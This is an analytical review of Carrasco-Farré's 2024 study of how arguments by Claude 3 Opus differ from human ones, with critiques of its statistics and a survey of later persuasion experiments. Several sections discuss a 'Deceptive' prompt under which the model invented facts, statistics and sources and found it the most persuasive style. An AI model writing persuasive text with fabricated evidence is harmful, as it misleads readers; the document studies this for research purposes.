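# How arguments written by language models persuade: Carrasco-Farré's 2024 study of complexity and moral language

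## The experiment behind the data, and the claim that models persuade as well as people

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared persuasive texts by Claude 3 Opus, a large language model (LLM), with texts by people on the same subjects. It found that the model's texts were harder to read, more varied in vocabulary and richer in moral words. The two groups of texts scored almost the same on the paper's measure of positive and negative feeling.

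An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions. By early 2024 several experiments had suggested that LLMs could change readers' opinions, and Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who works on information systems at Toulouse Business School, wanted to know how they did it. The correction about emotion is needed because he groups sentiment and morality under the label "moral-emotional language", and some later writers have mistaken that label for his finding. *Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024), for example, states that LLMs use "Moral/emotional language" better than humans do.

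Carrasco-Farré used texts from an earlier experiment rather than running his own. Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published that experiment in April 2024 as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* and publicly released their claims, arguments and scores. Their main result was that the model and the human writers had persuaded readers about equally well. Carrasco-Farré's question about how LLMs match people assumes this result.

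### How Anthropic measured persuasion

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to hold settled views, because they thought opinions on heavily debated issues would hardly change. The topics included online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. Each topic had one supporting and one opposing claim, making 56 in total. One claim was "emotional AI companions should be regulated".

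For each claim, three randomly assigned people then each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, in any style they liked. The researchers told them that other participants would judge the arguments and that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus.

Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims, using four prompt styles. Compelling Case asked for an argument that would win over someone undecided, sceptical or opposed. Role-playing Expert (called Expert Rhetorics in Carrasco-Farré's tables) told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and to mix appeals to emotion, logic and credibility. Logical Reasoning asked for convincing logic to support the claim. Deceptive allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

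Each reader first saw a claim on its own and rated their agreement with it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). They then read one argument for the claim and rated their agreement again. The persuasiveness score is the second rating minus the first. Three readers read each argument, and the researchers averaged their scores, then averaged the results across all arguments from the same source. Scores for single arguments are rough, because one reader moving by one point changes an argument's score by a third of a point. The experiment's evidence therefore comes mainly from the averages for each source.

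The design gives four Claude 3 Opus arguments for each of 56 claims, or 224 arguments. With three ratings per argument, that makes 672 ratings, and Carrasco-Farré extracted the same number. He also extracted 57 ratings from a control condition and 522 ratings of human arguments, slightly more than the 504 expected from three writers per claim and three readers per argument.

In that control, participants read arguments by an older model, Claude 2, against undisputed facts such as the freezing point of water. Their opinions barely changed, so answering the same question twice does not by itself raise scores. The control is a weaker test of whether participants report a change of opinion to please the experimenter, because they are less likely to do this about a fact they know than about a topic on which their views are vague, such as AI companions. Anthropic concedes that some participants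 may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. This would presumably inflate the scores of human and model arguments alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the comparison between human and model authors.

### What "no significant difference" means here

The human arguments scored highest. Claude 3 Opus scored best of the five models tested, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between it and the human writers. Among both the small and the large models, each newer generation scored higher than the one before.

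Anthropic described the model as "roughly as persuasive as humans", but some later accounts left out "roughly". Axios' headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), omits it, although the article quotes the more careful wording. Carrasco-Farré writes that LLMs and humans "possess equal persuasive abilities".

The test does not support that last step. A t-test assumes that two true averages are equal and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If chance would do so fairly often, the researcher cannot reject equality, but cannot reject a range of small real gaps either. To show equality within some tolerance, a researcher would use an equivalence test. This means choosing in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible, then checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within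 that limit in either direction. Anthropic describes only t-tests, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction guards against false positives but makes a real gap easier to miss.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that individual shifts have a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible given that most readers moved by zero or one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

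√(1/672 + 1/522) ≈ 0.058 points,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.11 points either way. (This treats all ratings as independent. Since three readers share each argument, the true interval is probably wider.) A human lead of a tenth of a point would escape detection more often than not. That is the equivalent of one reader in ten moving one step further, which is small but not obviously negligible on a scale where hardly anyone moves two steps. So people came out ahead by an amount that the experiment could not distinguish from zero. For Carrasco-Farré's purposes that may be enough, since what puzzles him is that quite different wording led to similar results, and "similar" would do.

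Averaging over prompt styles is a more awkward problem. The human writers had one open instruction, while the model's score combines four prompt styles, so the average could hide one style that beat the human writers and another that lost to them. One style, Deceptive, also allowed the model to make things up, which the human writers were free to do but not invited to. If the Deceptive arguments scored *x* points above the model's overall average, the other three styles must have averaged *x*/3 below it. Anthropic did find Deceptive the most persuasive style across its models. If the same held for Claude 3 Opus, the model's honest arguments trailed the human ones by more than the published comparison suggests. The published average doesn't cleanly measure the potential for misuse either, because a propagandist would use the best-scoring style rather than all four.

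Anthropic named further limits. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, so the result applies to lay writing, and the company acknowledged that professionals might have been more persuasive than both the lay writers and the models. Readers saw a single text and could not reply to it, whereas much persuasion happens in conversation. Anchoring may also have affected the ratings, since people who have just given a rating are reluctant to move far from it. This matters for the claim of parity because anchoring would pull all persuasion scores towards zero and so shrink any difference between human and model authors.

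### The parity claim since 2024

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the direct comparisons between LLMs and people available by May 2025. Seven studies met their criteria, providing 12 separate estimates from 17,422 participants. The Anthropic experiment is not among them, so their result is separate evidence. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of LLMs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

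This supports parity better than a non-significant test alone would, because the interval excludes an average advantage of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. But the average combines studies with differing results. *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 76%. The studies range from single messages by GPT-3 to live dialogues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They include *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive in a quiz than people who had a cash incentive to persuade.

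Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why results varied between studies. No single factor reached significance. A regression combining model, format and subject accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, and in it dialogue did much better than single messages. It is hard to put much weight on this because the regression estimates five effects and an intercept from 12 data points, and the authors warn of overfitting.

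The results of individual studies depend heavily on who and what the model is compared with. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found GPT-3 about as persuasive as lay writers on questions such as carbon taxes and a ban on assault weapons. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debate pairs that did not end in a tie. In Carrasco-Farré's summary of an earlier version of the study, GPT-4's lead without this information was smaller and not statistically significant.

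Neither of those studies used professional persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did, comparing GPT-4 with eight political consultants. The researchers showed 4,955 Americans single messages of under 200 words, a format close to Anthropic's. Given a plain instruction, GPT-4 wrote messages that moved opinion further than the consultants' by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. The advantage came from right-leaning messages, such as those in favour of deportations, and all eight consultants were Democrats. On left-leaning messages, where the consultants presumably believed what they wrote, they were about as persuasive as GPT-4. This is still a strong result for GPT-4, but less secure evidence that it is more persuasive than experts.

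These results come from older models, and even Claude 3 Opus is several generations behind current systems. Experiments with newer models no longer point to parity between models and people, at least in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points over a placebo, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference. However, the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The result is therefore more informative about how chatbots compare with campaign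 advertising than about whether they argue better than people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set people and models the same task. Their models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and their persuaders, human and AI, held text conversations with British participants about policy. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted attitudes further than every group of human persuaders:

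| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

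The models' lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed. In ordinary use, the models wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the gap between the models and debaters who had since received extra coaching was 0.0 points, a non-significant difference with a narrow interval, from −1.7 to 1.6.

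For the 2024 data, Anthropic gave both people and models about 250 words and a single turn, so the results could not show any advantage a model gains from writing more and faster. The near-parity in these short texts is therefore compatible with a clear lead for models in free conversation. The dialogue experiments do not show whether a current model would beat lay writers at Anthropic's original task, though it would be surprising if it did worse than Claude 3 Opus.

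The lead in conversation also shrinks with time. When the same team questioned participants from the attitude experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, doubts that the advantage carries over outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

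## What Carrasco-Farré measured and found

Carrasco-Farré used 1,251 ratings from Anthropic's data, though he calls them "1,251 participants" in his abstract. Each rating has its own row in the data, so an argument with three readers fills three rows. Anthropic counted 3,832 unique participants in the whole experiment. Carrasco-Farré's main comparison is between the 672 ratings of arguments by Claude 3 Opus and the 522 ratings of arguments by people. The 1,251 ratings also include those from the control condition, which he leaves out of this comparison.

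Carrasco-Farré scored the texts on four measures and used t-tests to compare the model's average with the human average on each. These tests did not use the readers' ratings.

Two of the four measures, readability and variety of vocabulary, stand for cognitive effort, the work a text presumably demands of its reader. The other two, sentiment and moral words, make up what he calls moral-emotional language. He had used the same kinds of measure in a 2022 study of misinformation, which compared reliable news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, junk science and other unreliable material in more than 92,000 articles. In a blog post about that study for the London School of Economics, he remarked that simpler messages spread more widely, which helps to explain why harder but equally persuasive arguments puzzled him.

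### The four measures

The readability grade is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 20.06 − 15.59, or about 12.3, the level of the last year of high school. A gap of 1.1 grades equals about 2.8 more words per sentence, since each extra word adds 0.39. If sentence length stays the same, the gap equals roughly one more syllable in every eleven words.

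Word perplexity measures variety of vocabulary. If *p* is the share of a text's words taken up by one particular word, then

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, and word perplexity = 2 raised to the entropy,

where the sum runs over all the different words in the text. A text of 100 different words, each used once, has a word perplexity of 100. Repetition lowers the score. "The cat saw the dog" contains four different words but scores only 3.8, because "the" fills two of the five places. In AI research "perplexity" usually means how badly a language model predicts a text, and a reader who knows that sense could easily misread this result. Carrasco-Farré's version needs no language model, only a count of the words.

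He measured sentiment with AFINN, a list that gives emotional words whole-number values from −5 to +5, and added up the values in each text. "Good" counts +3 and "bad" −3, so a text whose only listed words are these two scores zero, the same as a text with no listed words. The score therefore shows whether a text is positive or negative overall, but it is a poor measure of how much emotion the text contains.

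The moral word count is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong intuitively, using a few inherited templates. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes the five usual ones. Care is about protecting the vulnerable and not harming others, and fairness is about exchange without cheating. Loyalty concerns groups such as the family, the nation or the team. Authority concerns respect for those higher in a hierarchy, and sanctity (or purity) involves disgust at what seems impure. Their respective opposites are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation.

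Researchers have compiled dictionaries of words that express these concerns. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* gives "compassion" and "brutality" as examples for care and harm, and "duty" and "overthrowing" for authority and subversion. The second version of the standard moral dictionary for English has about 210 words per category, up from about 32 in the first. A program looks up each word of a text in such a dictionary and counts words for the five virtues as positive and words for the five vices as negative. A negative moral word doesn't necessarily make an argument hostile, since a writer can mention cruelty to ask for protection from it.

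### Model against human

| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | Human | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability grade | 13.26 | 12.16 | 1.10 (0.83 to 1.36) |
| Word perplexity | 111.39 | 102.69 | 8.70 (7.38 to 10.01) |
| Sentiment score | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 (−1.36 to 1.39) |
| Moral word count | 12.09 | 9.91 | 2.18 (1.44 to 2.92) |
| Positive moral words | 8.66 | 7.32 | 1.34 (0.77 to 1.92) |
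| Negative moral words | 3.43 | 2.60 | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.20) |

Every difference except the one in sentiment is statistically significant, with p below 0.001. The average human argument suits a reader finishing high school, while the average model argument suits one in the first year of university. In a 250-word text, people used about 10 moral words and the model used about 12.

These gaps are easier to judge against the spread between individual texts, which can be calculated from the intervals and the numbers of rows. The two groups differ most in vocabulary, with a gap in word perplexity of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation for readability and about a third for the moral word count. A randomly chosen model argument would have a higher moral word count than a randomly chosen human one only about six times in ten.

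The difference in sentiment was not significant, and the interval, taken at face value, rules out an average gap of more than about 1.4 points in either direction. That is less than half the value of a single "good", so the two groups were very close in their balance of positive and negative words. Carrasco-Farré notes that this departs from previous research, which had led him to expect a difference in emotional content.

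Seven of the ten moral categories differed significantly:

| Foundation and its opposite | Positive words, model and human | Negative words, model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | 3.44 and 2.99 | 1.63 and 1.27 |
| Fairness / cheating | 0.92 and 0.68 | 0.76 and 0.49 |
| Loyalty / betrayal | 1.81 and 1.73 (not significant) | 0.02 and 0.006 |
| Authority / subversion | 1.80 and 1.40 | 0.13 and 0.09 (not significant) |
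| Sanctity / degradation | 0.70 and 0.52 | 0.91 and 0.75 (not significant) |

Words about care and harm and about fairness and cheating make up about 60% of the model's surplus of moral words, and words about authority make up nearly half of the rest. The betrayal result is significant at p = 0.047 but close to meaningless, because an average of 0.006 over 522 rows comes to three rows, which all reflect one word in one human argument.

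Carrasco-Farré also compared single words, using a test of proportions. The model used "suffering" 111 times against the human writers' 9, "protect" 162 times against 51, "dignity" 60 against 9 and "inequalities" 24 against 3. The human writers made more use of "love" (30 times against 9), "country" (48 against 24), "sharing" (21 against 9), "scams" (12 against 3) and "racism" (9 against 3). His p-values fit a comparison between each word's share of all the moral words in the model's arguments and its share in the human ones. That would explain why he lists "law" as equally common in both, although the model used it 42 times and the human writers 27.

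The human list is weak evidence that people name particular wrongs while the model writes about harm in general. All of these counts are multiples of three, which would make sense if each argument was counted once per reader. "Suffering" would then occur 37 times in the model's arguments and three times in the human ones, which is still a large gap. But "racism" would occur three times in the human arguments and once in the model's, a difference that a single writer could have produced.

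### The results by prompt style

The figures so far combine the models' arguments from four prompt styles. Carrasco-Farré also compared each style separately with the human arguments, correcting for the number of comparisons. In the table, "higher" means significantly higher than in the human arguments.

| Prompt style | Readability grade | Word perplexity | Sentiment score | Positive moral words | Negative moral words |
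|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling Case | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 0.402) | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.014) |
| Deceptive | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 0.105) | No difference (p = 0.145) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Expert Rhetorics | **No difference (p = 0.945)** | Higher (p < 0.001) | **Higher (p = 0.036)** | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.041) |
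| Logical Reasoning | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 0.501) | Higher (p = 0.002) | Higher (p = 0.040) |

The total moral word count was higher in all four styles that Anthropic instructed the model to use (p < 0.001), and so was word perplexity.

Readability does depend on the prompt style. Under Expert Rhetorics, Claude 3 Opus produced arguments that were no harder to read than the human ones. The p-value of 0.945 means the two averages were almost the same, so the smaller number of texts per style does not explain the lack of a difference. If Expert Rhetorics scored about 12.2, like the human arguments, the other three styles must have averaged about 13.6 to give the pooled 13.26. The overall finding that the model's arguments were harder to read therefore combines three styles with an average gap of about a grade and a half and one with almost no gap. The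 model's long sentences and long words look more like a response to certain instructions than a fixed tendency.

Expert Rhetorics is also the exception on sentiment. Its prompt was the only one of the four with an instruction to appeal to emotion, and its arguments were slightly more positive than the human ones. The pooled averages are nearly equal, so the other three styles together must have been slightly less positive than the human arguments, which offset the difference.

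The Deceptive prompt allowed the model to invent facts and sources. With it, the model used more words for vices than people did, especially for harm and cheating, but not significantly more words for virtues. Carrasco-Farré infers that LLMs can write morally charged misinformation that is at least as persuasive as misinformation written by people. The data cannot support that comparison, because nobody asked the human writers for misinformation. They were defending a claim as well as they could, and presumably most of them were honest.

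The results for individual moral foundations vary more from style to style. Words for care were significantly more common than in the human arguments only under Compelling Case, and words for sanctity only under Expert Rhetorics. Words for authority were significantly more common under Compelling Case and Logical Reasoning, and words for fairness under Compelling Case and Expert Rhetorics. No foundation, positive or negative, differed significantly in all four styles. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each style supplies only a quarter of the model's rows and small differences are harder to detect in smaller groups. Carrasco-Farré interprets the results as evidence that LLMs can adjust their arguments to the prompt, and the readability figures do support that.

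### What he concluded

Carrasco-Farré sums up his finding as "no equivalence in process despite equivalence in outcome". People and the model persuaded readers about equally, in his view, but used different strategies.

The terms "strategy" and "process" go beyond what the study measured. It shows that two sets of texts differ in some features of their wording, but not whether readers changed their minds for different reasons, because nobody asked them. If readers responded mainly to the reasons an argument gave, and both sets of texts gave similarly good ones, the process of persuasion would be the same in both cases, and the differences in sentence length and moral vocabulary would have little effect. The tests also don't show that the model chose its wording to persuade, since it might use long words and moral terms in any policy essay.

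In his discussion section, Carrasco-Farré writes that he did not set out "to prove a causal relationship" between the strategies and persuasion, only to establish that the strategies differ. He correctly adds that equal results do not show that the features have no effect, because their effects could offset one another. He is less careful in the final paragraph, where he writes that "LLMs' persuasive abilities stem from their strategic use of grammatical and lexical complexity" and from their use of moral language.

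"Stem from" is a causal claim, and it is the one he had said he was not trying to prove. His analysis doesn't support it, since the t-tests only compare authors with each other. To connect wording with persuasion, he would at least have had to check whether the harder or more moral arguments shifted readers further than the others did. The closing sentence therefore oversells the study, which the disclaimer describes accurately. The title changed in a similar way, from why LLMs are as persuasive as humans in the version of 14 April 2024 to how they are in the revised version, which is a question that a comparison of wording is better able to answer.

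### How later papers report the study

Later authors have mostly cited the study in a single clause, sometimes wrongly. In the introduction to their quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues cite Carrasco-Farré when suggesting that LLMs may have an advantage because "they can generate arguments with less effort". The effort in his title is the reader's, and he found that the model's arguments required more of it. He did not measure the effort of producing an argument. In the same sentence, they cite a different paper, by Rescala and colleagues, for the finding that LLMs engage more deeply with moral language. Elsewhere in the introduction, they cite both Carrasco-Farré and Costello and colleagues for the result that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. That result comes from Costello and colleagues, and Carrasco-Farré only discusses it.

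The second example is *Persuasion Games*, in which Ramani and colleagues credit Carrasco-Farré with the finding that LLMs are "better than humans" at using both cognitive load and moral or emotional language. Carrasco-Farré's study found that the model used more moral words, but it could not show that the model used them better, because its starting point was that LLMs and humans had persuaded equally well. Similarly, a text that imposes more cognitive load is harder to read, which does not obviously make it better. The study reported no difference in emotional language.

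A reader who skipped the results could reasonably conclude from Carrasco-Farré's discussion that the model's arguments were more emotional than the human ones. He reports equal sentiment scores, but later writes of the "significant usage of moral-emotional language by LLMs" and suggests that they may be using emotional as well as moral appeals to reach human levels of persuasion.

Other papers describe the findings accurately and just as briefly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that Carrasco-Farré found LLM arguments less readable and more complex. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) mentions that they used more complex grammar and engaged more deeply with moral language, and makes no claim about emotion.

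## Whether the differences in wording hold up

### Each text counted three times

Carrasco-Farré's t-tests treat every row of the data as a separate text, although each text appears in three rows, one for each reader. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* and counted 3,939 rows. Five models, each writing in four prompt styles on 56 claims, with three readers per text, account for 3,360 of these. The remaining rows are 522 for human texts and 57 for controls. At three rows per text, the tests therefore compare only 224 different texts by Claude 3 Opus with 174 by people.

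The printed counts for individual moral words are all multiples of three, which indicates that Carrasco-Farré did not remove the repeats before comparing the texts.

The repetition doesn't change the averages, so the gaps between the model and the human writers stay the same size, but it makes those gaps look more certain than they are. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of texts. Including every text three times triples *n* but leaves the standard deviation almost unchanged, so the standard error comes out too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The last column below shows Carrasco-Farré's published intervals widened by that factor, a recalculation he did not publish.

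| Measure | Difference, model minus human | Published 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability grade | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.36 | 0.64 to 1.55 |
| Word perplexity | 8.70 | 7.38 to 10.01 | 6.42 to 10.97 |
| Sentiment score | 0.02 | −1.36 to 1.39 | −2.37 to 2.40 |
| Moral word count | 2.18 | 1.44 to 2.92 | 0.90 to 3.46 |
| Care | 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.78 | −0.12 to 1.02 |
| Fairness | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
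| Authority | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Harm | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.57 | −0.02 to 0.73 |
| Cheating | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.50 |

The three main contrasts hold up comfortably, but most of the results for single moral foundations do not. Fairness is almost exactly at zero, and only cheating is clear of it. Even the cheating result is doubtful, because it is the best of ten and its corrected p-value is about 0.02. Carrasco-Farré adjusted for multiple comparisons only when he compared prompt styles. The data support the claim that the model used more moral words, but there is little evidence about which moral concerns it favoured.

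The results by prompt style weaken more, because each style now has 56 texts instead of 168 rows. The slightly more positive sentiment under Expert Rhetorics, published with a p-value of 0.036, would have a p-value above 0.2, so it would no longer be an exception. The surplus of negative moral words probably holds only under Deceptive. The readability results change less. Expert Rhetorics is still level with the human arguments, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 grades either way, and the other three styles are still clearly harder to read.

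Dividing by three is a simplification. The four model texts on each claim come from one model and probably resemble one another, which would make the true intervals even wider. But both groups wrote about the same 56 claims, so comparing texts within each claim would remove the variation due to subject matter and could narrow the intervals.

### Length

Neither Anthropic nor Carrasco-Farré reports how close the arguments came to the requested 250 words, and two of his measures depend on length.

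The moral word count isn't adjusted for text length, so longer texts will usually score higher even if their writers are no more inclined to moralise. The model's average is 22% above the human one. If the model's texts were also 22% longer (250 words against 205, say), both groups would have used moral words at the same rate. Even if the model's texts were only about 9% longer, the result would be in doubt, because the remaining gap would be only about as large as the corrected margin of error.

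Word perplexity also rises with length, because its highest possible value is the number of words in the text. It rises more slowly than length, since longer texts repeat more of their words. A length difference would therefore have to exceed 8.5% to produce the 8.5% gap in word perplexity, but a difference of 22% would probably be enough. The gap in readability is much less likely to be caused by length, because the readability formula uses averages per sentence and per word.

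It is hard to guess whether the LLM or human arguments are longer. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals by an LLM and by people, most of them under 50 words. The LLM's appeals were a little shorter than those of academically trained writers but longer than those of lay writers with an incentive, who are the closer match to Anthropic's participants. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how LLMs rewrite human arguments, the models shortened them by averages of 5% to 37%. Anthropic released its texts, so a word count would show which are longer, and dividing each text's moral word count by its length would correct for any difference.

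### What the measures miss

There is some evidence that LLMs add both positive and negative words when they change a text. Because these cancel out in the sentiment score, the score could understate the change.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. In their general revisions, the models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. When the students revised their own essays, the changes were typically under 5%.

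Claude 3 Opus could have written noticeably more emotional arguments than the people did without a clear difference in Carrasco-Farré's sentiment scores, because positive and negative words cancel out. For example, an argument with ten positive words worth 2 points each and ten negative words worth −2 each scores zero. With 40% more positive words and 30% more negative ones, it would have 27 emotional words instead of 20 but score only 2, a difference that fits inside the corrected interval for sentiment. His moral results hint slightly at this, since the model used more words for both virtues and vices, and many such words carry feeling. Counting positive and negative words separately, or adding up their values without the minus signs, would be a better test.

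For the moral measure, the problem is that its description does not match its results very well. Carrasco-Farré writes that he used the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which its makers built from passages that members of the public had marked as moral. In its standard form, the eMFD gives each word a probability of belonging to each of the five foundations and a score for how positive or negative its usual context is, so a text's scores are fractions. Carrasco-Farré instead reports counts of whole words under ten headings, the format used with older dictionaries. He may have used one of those, or converted the probabilities into lists with some cut-off, but he doesn't describe such a step, so anyone trying to reproduce the counts would have to guess how he got them.

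Whichever dictionary the study used, it counted moral words without considering their context. The dictionary's entries include "law", "country", "family", "helps" and "sharing", all of which can appear in a policy argument without any moral appeal. The problem is smaller because the people and the language models argued about the same claims, so both would need the word "law" when the subject called for it. But one author may still write "the law" where another writes "the rules".

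Nobody measured cognitive effort. The data contain ratings of agreement, but no reading times, comprehension questions or reports of how difficult readers found the texts. The readability grade is a rough substitute. It would give a clear sentence the same score if the words were scrambled. It also counts "inequalities" as a hard word because it has five syllables, though few adults would find it difficult. Word perplexity does not account for how rare the words are, so a text with many different everyday words can score high. Carrasco-Farré acknowledges part of this, noting that his measures leave out cultural references and idioms. It is fair to call a text with a higher readability grade "harder to read", but the data don't show whether Anthropic's readers worked any harder.

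### The same contrasts in other models

Several comparisons using other models also find LLM texts harder to read. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, the LLM's appeals had higher Flesch-Kincaid grades than the human ones, by 1.21 standard deviations in one study and 1.07 in the other. Both gaps are more than twice the one in Carrasco-Farré's data. But the texts were very short, and one extra syllable in a 36-word appeal raises its score by a third of a grade.

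For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), researchers had LLMs rewrite existing texts to sound either more or less persuasive. They scored the results for Flesch reading ease, a related scale on which higher means easier and 60 to 70 is plain English. The originals averaged 68.1 and the rewritten texts 51.2. The rewritten texts scored about the same whether the models were told to sound more persuasive or less, which counts against the idea that models use complexity as a persuasive strategy.

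*CLEAR* is a partial exception. Its models used longer words but shorter sentences, and these push the readability grade in opposite directions.

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared wording in much more detail. They started with 1,500 persuasive English texts by people, drawn equally from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and authorities, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's opinions. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) paraphrased each text, rewrote it with subtler persuasion, rewrote it with stronger persuasion, and wrote a new text freely from a one-sentence summary. The researchers named the resulting collection Persuaficial.

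They then compared each pair of texts on 196 features of language. Their measure was a paired version of Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. (It is not directly comparable with the gaps in Carrasco-Farré's data, where the texts have no such partners.)

The models' texts differed most consistently from the human texts in having a more varied vocabulary. One measure, the number of different content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) as a share of all words, was among the five largest differences in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and method, with *d* between 0.70 and 1.41. Length is unlikely to explain most of this, because such shares normally fall as texts get longer, and the models' paraphrases and rewritten versions averaged 79 to 87 words, against 72 for the human texts. This comparison therefore seems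 to support Carrasco-Farré's finding about vocabulary more strongly than his own data could.

His description of the model's grammar as more complex is less well supported. Sentence length was among the five largest differences only for Llama. Inverted word order was more typical of people, and Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that the models' free texts may be structurally simpler. Long words can raise a readability grade even when the grammar is simple.

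Modzelewski and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the extra moral words may simply reflect a general difference in style. The models used more content words and fewer function words, such as articles and pronouns. Abdulhai and colleagues found something similar when they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays written largely by an LLM had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and about half as many pronouns as essays by people working alone. A text with more nouns and adjectives will match more entries in almost any dictionary of content words, including a moral one. To tell whether the models favor moral language in particular, one would need to know whether moral words make up a larger share of their content words. Modzelewski and colleagues did not count moral words, so their results cannot directly confirm or contradict this part of Carrasco-Farré's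 study.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* audited persuasive techniques instead of kinds of word. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, based on questions from Reddit. They compared 7,657 model replies with 372 popular human comments on the same posts. To label the techniques, they used an LLM that they had first tested against labels by two people. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the model replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 percentage points more common in the human comments.

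The gap in logical appeals arises partly because over a third of the human comments used no persuasive technique. Among those that did, about 36% appealed to logic, still only about half the models' rate. The comparison is also loose, because it sets turns in a simulated conversation against single comments that other users had voted up. If it holds, it complicates the finding that human and model arguments were equally emotional, though an appeal to fear or anger differs from a count of negative words.

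The request strongly affects how emotional a model's argument is. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) studied persuasive texts by 12 models, including Claude 3 Opus, on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. They had no human texts for comparison. Their software reported the percentage of words in each category, so differences in length did not inflate the results.

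Prompts for emotional arguments produced more positive and more negative emotion words than prompts for rational ones, a difference that a net sentiment score can hide. They also produced more words associated with thinking, such as words for insight and certainty. Anger, however, was more common in the rational arguments. A third prompt asked for neither kind of argument, and its texts had the fewest emotion words overall but often the most negative tone. This comparison is harder to interpret because the emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality, and the third did not.

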